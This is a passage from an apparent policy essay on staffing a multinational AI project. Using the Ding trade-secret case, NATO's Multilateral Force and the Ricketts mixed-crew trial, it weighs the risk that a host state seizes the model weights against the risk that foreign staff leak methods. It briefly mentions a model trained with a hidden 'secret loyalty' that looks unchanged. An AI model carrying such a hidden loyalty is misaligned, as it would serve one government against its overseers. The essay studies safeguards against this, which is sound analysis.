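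A laboratory that downloads a model also does not learn how to build the next one. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A Dutch laboratory can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its staff would still have to work out much of how Moonshot made it. A Dutch engineer returning from the joint project could supply that kind of knowledge.

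The lag is probably also longer than it looks, because developers do not release everything they have. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Tang Jie, chief scientist of China's Zhipu AI, said in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies have many unreleased models. Suppose a developer keeps a model private for six months and an open-weight rival matches it three months after release. The real lag is then nine months, and knowing the developer's current methods would cut the computing the rival needs by about 56 percent. A joint project that kept its best models private would likewise make its employees' knowledge more valuable.

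The lag also combines the effects of everything that helped the rivals catch up, so it cannot show how much insiders contributed. One common way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Toner judged several other factors at least as important.

Some of these routes may be closing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argued in November that Chinese companies had stayed close by using smuggled Nvidia chips, chips they rented abroad and the outputs of American models, and that the American government and laboratories had moved to block all three that month. It is too early to tell whether they will succeed, but if they do, the open-weight lag should grow and inside knowledge should become more valuable. Similarly, the better a joint project protected its models against outsiders, the more a member state could gain from having staff inside.

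### Researchers who change employers

AI researchers regularly move between companies, which is the closest ordinary parallel to a secondee going home. The evidence about what they take with them is weak. RAND's experts thought former employees were an easy source of secrets, but they were judging what an attacker could do, not measuring how often secrets leak this way.

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, returned to China from an American institution, and his company now makes the best open-weight model. His case shows that someone who has worked abroad can go home and build a very strong program, but not that secrets from a previous employer made the difference. A talented researcher would also bring home skill, contacts and a good sense of which problems to work on, and a joint project could not reasonably ask a secondee to give these back.

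Someone who moves between two leading AI companies can usually apply new ideas at once, because the new employer already has plenty of computing power and experienced staff. A secondee might go home to a program that has neither. So even if good figures existed on how much such moves help the new employer, they would probably overstate how much a secondee could help a small national program.

They could also understate it. When a researcher joins a competitor, the former employer can refuse to share anything more. But a secondee's home government can send a replacement, and it can choose its secondees based on what its own program needs.

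### The Linwei Ding case

Court cases show what some departing employees have taken. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019, began copying confidential documents from Google's network to a personal account in May 2022, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Ding continued until April 2023 and copied more than 2,000 pages.

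While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another in Shanghai. Ding told potential investors that it would be possible to build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Less than two weeks before resigning in December 2023, Ding downloaded the documents to a personal computer.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. But in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage verdicts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of this. The theft verdicts stood. Ding was appealing by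 the time the State Department sanctioned the startup and related businesses in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The stolen documents covered chip designs and the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large models. They were quite different from an idea that someone could pass on in conversation. They might have helped a company build and run a large data center, which a returning researcher would otherwise find hard to do. But Ding still had to find investors to pay for the machines.

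This one theft is a poor guide to the danger of leaks. The judge called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in a ruling quoted by Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and an intelligence service would presumably have done better. Prosecutions also tend to involve people who copy files, because copying leaves a record. An engineer who remembers useful methods and explains them to a new employer leaves no such record, so cases like Ding's provide very little evidence of how often that happens.

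A secondee might also be allowed to do some of what Ding did secretly. The documents Ding took clearly belonged to Google, and he had no right to take them. But a Dutch engineer's government would partly own the project, and its agreement with the other members might allow it to receive some technical information. To prove a theft, the project would need precise rules about what the engineer could tell the Dutch government and what a Dutch laboratory could use, and it would still depend on the Dutch government to enforce them.

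## How much protection foreign staff give, and when it outweighs the leaks

None of the joint projects described so far shows foreign staff stopping a seizure. The British scientists at Los Alamos could do nothing when the United States ended the partnership in 1946, and no government has tried to break out of Urenco. The closest precedent is a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that NATO planned in the early 1960s. Each ship was to have a crew from several countries so that no country could use the missiles alone. NATO never built the fleet, but its members argued about it for years and tried out a mixed crew on an American destroyer.

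### A fleet that no country could use alone

By 1960 many Europeans doubted that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them if the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return. Britain had its own bombs, France had just tested one, and American officials worried that West Germany might build one next. The officials wanted to give Europeans a share in a nuclear force without giving any one country a force of its own.

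One early idea was to move missiles around Western Europe on barges, railway cars and trucks. This would protect them from a Soviet attack, but Duncan explains in *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* that it would also leave them open to seizure by a single country's forces. The planners therefore wanted crews of mixed nationality. The American, British and French governments did not accept the plan.

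In *The North Atlantic Nations* (1960), Robert Bowie, a Harvard professor writing for the State Department, proposed a submarine fleet with about 200 Polaris missiles, which NATO members would own, finance and operate together. The staff would be multinational "down to and including the firing crews". Bowie thought joint ownership or joint command would not be enough, because a country that supplied a submarine's whole crew could withdraw the submarine and use it as its own. Relying on shared repair yards might cause that country trouble in the long run, but it would not stop the country from firing the missiles straight away. An AI project with a multinational board and an all-American staff would have the same weakness.

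President Eisenhower liked the plan and, as Bowie later recalled, thought of the crews as "a sort of Foreign Legion loyal to NATO". The United States offered in December 1960 to help create the force. Under President Kennedy, the plan switched from submarines to surface ships and became known as the Multilateral Force. According to The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success*, the force would have had 25 ships that looked like merchant vessels, each carrying eight Polaris missiles.

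These ships would have been easier to protect than an AI project. A ship at sea has no host state, whereas a data center is within reach of its host government's police. Seizing one ship would also have yielded only eight of the force's 200 missiles, while copying a model's weights once gives someone the entire product.

The crews were also there mainly to restrain the weaker members. The United States had a far larger nuclear force, so it had no need to steal this one. Bowie had wanted a force that the Europeans could use without American consent, but Washington later insisted on a veto. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told British ministers in December 1964 that the United States could not belong to a force without a veto, according to an American record of the talks, *Memorandum of Conversation* (1964). So even a successful fleet would have shown little about whether foreign staff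 can restrain the strongest member, which is what partners in an American-led AI project would most want to know.

### The trial aboard USS Claude V. Ricketts

Kennedy wanted to try out a mixed-nationality crew before anyone built the Multilateral Force's ships, both to test the idea and to show that the United States was still interested in the force. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 253*, McGeorge Bundy (1963) passed on Kennedy's request for a study of putting such a crew on a ship in the American Sixth Fleet. President Johnson approved the trial in January 1964. By then, Dean Rusk reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson*, West Germany, Greece, Turkey, Italy and Britain wanted to take part, the Netherlands was still deciding and Belgium had declined. The Dutch eventually joined.

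The navy used a guided-missile destroyer, the Claude V. Ricketts, which sailed with a mixed crew from June 1964 to the end of 1965. The table shows who was aboard. The American figures match those in *The Big Nickel*, but the others come from a photo caption, *NATO sailors on USS Claude V. Ricketts (DDG-5) in 1965*, and may not be exact.

| Country | Officers | Sailors | Share of the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
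| United States | 10 | 164 | 53% |
| West Germany | 2 | 40 | 13% |
| Italy | 2 | 30 | 10% |
| Greece | 2 | 24 | 8% |
| Britain | 2 | 24 | 8% |
| Netherlands | 1 | 17 | 5% |
| Turkey | 1 | 10 | 3% |

The policy was that no nation should supply more than 40 percent of any department. But Americans made up 53 percent of the crew, so they must have exceeded 40 percent in at least one department. Either the limit applied only to the other countries or the navy did not fully keep to it. The captain and second-in-command were also American.

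Everyone worked in English. On a typical watch, an Italian officer might be in charge of the bridge with a Dutch deputy, a German at the wheel and a British boatswain's mate. Sleeping quarters were grouped by job rather than nationality, and the captain handled discipline together with the senior officer from the offender's country. The foreign sailors trained at home and at American navy schools, then spent several weeks taking over from the Americans.

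Paul Nitze, the secretary of the navy, said the trial had achieved its aim of showing that men of different nations could run a complex modern warship "smoothly and effectively". Priest (2005), in *In Common Cause*, also judges it a considerable success, though he sees long-term disadvantages in running a ship this way. Supporters of a joint AI project can therefore fairly cite the trial as decent evidence that a mixed staff can operate complicated machinery without language or discipline problems getting in the way.

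It does not show that a mixed crew can prevent a seizure. Nitze's stated aim was unrelated, and the Americans had nothing to seize because the ship already belonged to the US Navy. Nobody learned whether an Italian officer would have refused an improper order, or whether the Americans could have managed without the rest of the crew. They had the two most senior officers and more than half the sailors, so they could probably at least have brought the ship home.

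Even with a strict limit on each country's share of a department, one country's staff could sometimes fill an entire shift. Suppose firing a missile takes four people, and one country supplies 40 percent of those qualified for each post. If the duty roster is random, all four will come from that country about 2.6 percent of the time (0.4^4). With three shifts a day, that is about 28 shifts a year. A government planning a seizure needs only one such shift, and if it influences the roster, it can arrange one. A joint AI project would therefore need a rule for each shift as well as each department. For example, it could require anyone copying the model weights to get approval from someone on duty from another member state.

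### Whether the crews would have learned to build a bomb

The Soviet Union saw mixed crews as a step toward a West German bomb, according to *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear…* (Alberque, 2017). The Soviet foreign minister told Rusk in December 1964 that his government would regard the force "in whatever form" as a hostile act. But American officials wanted to give West Germany more say over nuclear weapons so that it would not seek its own.

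West German control also worried some people in Britain. In June 1964 Frank Allaun, a member of parliament, asked the defense secretary about the difficulties of letting West German officers control nuclear missiles (Hansard, 1964). The minister replied that the governments had not yet decided anything. Like most of the public debate, this exchange was about who could fire the missiles, not what the crews might learn about making them.

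American planners considered what the crews might learn. Bowie suggested that the United States keep formal custody of the warheads, solely to protect their design, and release them when NATO gave an agreed order. Custody would not give the United States a say over their use. American technicians could maintain the warheads at bases that the navy's own submarines needed anyway. A German sailor would then have learned to guard, check and fire a missile without seeing inside its warhead. American law already set a similar limit, allowing allies to know enough about nuclear weapons for training and planning but nothing important about designing or making the parts.

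Bowie saw no reason for the Europeans to object to this, but he considered what the United States should do if they pressed for full custody in peacetime. He wrote that it should strongly resist, but might have to consider giving way if the alternative was national nuclear programs. So even in the proposal, the separation between using the weapon and understanding how it worked was negotiable.

The submarines posed a separate risk of leaks, because a crew can fire a warhead without knowing how it works but has to learn quite a lot about a reactor to run it. Duncan recounts that Hyman Rickover, the admiral who ran the navy's reactor program, warned Congress in 1958 that the more countries had access to the navy's propulsion technology, the more likely it was to reach Moscow. Whatever Kennedy's reasons for switching to surface ships, the change meant that foreign sailors would no longer have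 needed to learn about submarine reactors.

In the 1964 talks, McNamara raised another difficulty with putting mixed crews in charge of Minuteman missiles based in the United States. The Americans were redesigning the missile and wanted to keep that from the Soviet Union, which would be hard with foreigners in the crews. Patrick Gordon Walker, the British foreign secretary, conceded that this was a powerful argument. Operators may thus notice a change in a system even if they cannot explain the engineering behind it. In an AI project, partners would want their staff to notice such changes, because a change might be the start of a seizure.

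Denis Healey, the British defense secretary, told the Americans that the most important benefit of nuclear sharing was that it would teach countries without nuclear weapons about the problems of running a nuclear force. He doubted that this required mixed-nationality crews on surface ships. Gordon Walker added that equality with the Germans depended on control of the weapons, not on who manned them. Britain's position was thus close to that of people who would share control of an AI project but not its technical posts.

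The plan was abandoned under Johnson, so nobody found out what knowledge German sailors would have taken home. The custody rules would probably have kept the warhead design from them, but they would still have gained experience with long-range missiles, which would have been useful to a country that later decided to build its own.

### Knowing enough to block or enough to copy

The dispute over the fleet suggests giving foreign staff posts that the operation cannot do without, but that don't teach them how to make the weapon, which they would need to know to copy it. To block misuse, they must also know what normal operation looks like and which orders are valid. A sailor who must turn one of two keys can prevent a launch while knowing almost nothing about warheads. The British at Los Alamos, by contrast, knew enough to help build a bomb at home but had no post from which they could stop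 the Americans from using theirs.

The table applies this distinction to AI. It is a rough judgment about how such a project might divide the work, not a finding from any study.

| Post in an AI project | What the holder could notice or block | What the holder would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Approving any copy of the weights | Removal of the finished model | Almost nothing about training |
| Managing passwords and building access | A plan to lock out the other members' staff | Who works on what |
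| Scheduling work on the computers | A large hidden training run | The size and timing of experiments |
| Keeping the computers running | Diversion of machines to another use | How to operate a large data center |
| Checking training data and code | A model trained to serve one government | Many of the methods |
| Developing training methods | Unexplained changes in the holder's own area | Nearly everything in that area |

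The first three posts are the most like a sailor's. A Dutch engineer who approves every copy of the weights can refuse to release them to a military site without knowing how the project trained the model. What the engineer learns in that post would be worth little to a Dutch laboratory, so the engineer could later go home without doing much damage. Someone who keeps the computers running would learn more, but mostly about engineering that a country could use only if it also had money and chips.

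These posts protect the project only if the host cannot work around them. On a ship, several people have to act before a missile can leave its tube, but in a data center, a manager with full control of the servers might be able to copy the weights without asking the Dutch engineer. The project would have to set up the machines so that the copying software did not run without the engineer's approval. Even then, a host with time and physical possession of the machines might defeat this safeguard, in which case the engineer would mainly help by warning the other governments of the attempt.

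Blocking is harder with AI than with a warhead in one respect. A sailor does not need to inspect a warhead's design, because it does the same thing whoever fires it. But a model with a secret loyalty can look unchanged, so somebody has to read the training data and code. No arrangement of keys and approvals can replace that inspection.

A few foreign inspectors could do that reading, while most of the foreign engineers worked in posts like the first four in the table. Foreign researchers who develop new methods would add the most to what a member state could copy. They are not obviously much better than the inspectors at blocking a seizure, so the best reason to hire them is probably their research ability.

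### Weighing a seizure against a leak

Mixed staffing is better than a single-nation staff if

fall in seizure risk × harm of a seizure > rise in leak risk × harm of a leak.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a single-nation project has a 6 percent chance of a seizure and a 40 percent chance of a serious leak, and that mixed staffing changes these to 3 percent and 70 percent. Mixed staffing then lowers the seizure risk by 3 percentage points and raises the leak risk by 30, so it is worthwhile only if a leak does less than a tenth of the harm of a seizure.

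If a seizure counts as 100 units of harm and a leak as 5, the expected harm is 8 units with a single-nation staff (6 from seizure and 2 from leaks) and 6.5 with a mixed one (3 and 3.5). If a leak counts as 15, the totals are 12 and 13.5, so the single-nation staff is better.

To use the formula, planners have to measure both harms on the same scale. One way is to estimate how much a leak raises the chance that somebody else ends up with sole control. If losing the project's methods to China would make Chinese domination 15 percentage points more likely, and the planners considered Chinese domination as bad as a seizure by the host, the leak would do at least 15 percent of the harm of a seizure, which is over the limit in the example. A leak to a Dutch laboratory with few computers might barely raise the chance of sole control. Planners could make a similar estimate of how much more likely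 an accident becomes if the project has to hurry.

It is better to treat leaks to members and leaks to rivals separately, because the harm depends so much on the recipient. Suppose a leak to a member does 4 units of harm and a leak to a rival does 20. If mixed staffing raises the chance of a member leak by 25 points and of a rival leak by 5, the added harm is 2 units, less than the 3 units the project gains from greater protection. If the chance of a rival leak rises by 15 points instead, the added harm is 4 units and mixed staffing is no longer worthwhile. The result can depend on a few careless or disloyal people, even if most foreign staff talk only to their own governments. Some member leaks will also become rival leaks, because a member may pass on what it learns or fail to guard it.

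An overall figure can also hide large differences between posts. Suppose the project first puts foreign staff only in posts like those at the top of the table. This cuts the seizure risk from 6 to 4 percent and raises the leak risk from 40 to 45 percent, so it is worthwhile if a leak does less than 40 percent of the harm of a seizure. The project then adds foreign researchers, which cuts the seizure risk from 4 to 3 percent and raises the leak risk from 45 to 70 percent. This second step is worthwhile only if a leak does less than 4 percent of the harm of a seizure. Together the two steps match the original example, where the limit was 10 percent. If a leak does 8 percent of the harm of a seizure, the two steps together are better than having no foreign staff, but the project would do better to stop after the first.

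### What changes the answer

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the original example. The last column shows how harmful a leak can be, compared with a seizure, before mixed staffing stops being worthwhile.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable harm of a leak, as a share of the harm of a seizure |
|---|---|
| Original example | 10% |
| Foreign staff cut the seizure risk only from 6 to 5.5 percent | 1.7% |
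| A single-nation staff already has a 65 percent leak risk | 60% |
| Every leak does the same harm, however many there are | 4% |
| Mixed staffing makes national programs less likely | 17% |
| A leak makes a later seizure 30 percent less harmful | 9.7% |

The fall in seizure risk has the least evidence behind it. The Ricketts trial gives no reason to prefer a fall of three points to one of half a point. The size of the fall also depends heavily on how the seizure happens. Foreign operators could make it much harder to copy the weights secretly, but they might make almost no difference if soldiers arrived at the data center after the model was finished.

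The case for mixed staffing is much stronger if a single-nation project would leak almost as much. If the leak risk is already 65 percent without foreign staff, adding them raises it by only 5 points, so mixed staffing is acceptable even if a leak does more than half the harm of a seizure. This is roughly the situation if rivals have already penetrated the American laboratories. Reducing the leak risk from 65 to 40 percent would still be good under either kind of staffing, even though it would weaken the case for foreign staff.

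Using the chance of at least one leak also ignores the harm from any further leaks. If leaks occur independently at a steady rate, a 40 percent chance of at least one means about 0.5 leaks on average, and a 70 percent chance means about 1.2. Mixed staffing then adds about 0.7 leaks rather than 0.3, and if each does the same harm, the limit falls to around 4 percent. The same correction would cut the 60 percent in the previous case to about 20 percent. Counting the average number of leaks is probably better for AI, because methods go out of date quickly and a rival gains more from a steady supply than from one old secret. It would overstate the harm if the second leak mostly repeated the first.

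The 17 percent in the table comes from assuming that mixed staffing reduces the chance of rival national programs from 50 to 30 percent, and that such programs would do a tenth as much harm as a seizure. This reduction adds 2 units of benefit to the 3 from a lower seizure risk. If returning engineers instead encouraged their governments to compete, raising the chance to 60 percent, the limit would fall to about 7 percent.

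The Multilateral Force offers some evidence here, since one of its main purposes was to discourage national nuclear programs. McNamara told the British that the West German defense minister feared pressure at home for something more if Germany had no role in the force. After the allies dropped the plan, Germany continued to seek a share in owning, and possibly controlling, nuclear weapons, which Thomas Hughes, the State Department's intelligence chief, called a "hardware solution". Williams has more recently proposed reviving the Multilateral Force, partly to give Poland less reason to develop its own weapons.

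West Germany never built a bomb, even though the mixed-crew fleet never sailed. According to Alberque, NATO replaced the plan with a simpler solution, a permanent body in which members consulted on nuclear planning. American pressure and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons also restrained West Germany, so it is hard to say how much the consultation helped. Still, the case suggests that giving members a voice in decisions may discourage national programs even without mixed staffing. Planners comparing two ways of staffing a joint project should therefore count only the national programs that the staffing itself would prevent, not those that members would give up just because they had joined.

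Forecasts of this kind are also unreliable. In February 1963 McNamara told Kennedy that eight more countries would have nuclear weapons within ten years, but far fewer acquired them. A planner who relied on that forecast would have greatly overestimated what the fleet could achieve.

Supporters of mixed staffing also argue that leaked knowledge limits the power of whoever seizes the project. The last row of the table assumes that a leak makes a later seizure 30 percent less harmful, because others are closer to having the same technology. This assumption slightly favors single-nation staffing. Mixed staffing produces more leaks, but a leak can reduce the harm from a seizure only if both happen, and seizures are more common with a single-nation staff. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 2.4 percent with a single-nation staff (a 6 percent chance of seizure times a 40 percent chance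 of a leak) and 2.1 percent with a mixed one (3 percent times 70 percent).

Even if a leak made any later seizure completely harmless, the limit would drop only to 9 percent. The argument strengthens the case for mixed staffing when foreign staff provide little direct protection. If they cut the seizure risk only from 6 to 5 percent, the chance of both a leak and a seizure is 3.5 percent, and accounting for the reduced harm of a seizure after a leak raises the limit from 3.3 to 4.4 percent.

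Leaks might discourage the host from attempting a seizure by shortening its lead. If this lowered the seizure risk under mixed staffing from 3 to 2 percent, the limit would rise to about 13 percent. But a host that saw its lead disappearing might attempt a seizure sooner, while it still had an advantage. If that raised the risk to 4 percent, the limit would fall to about 7 percent.
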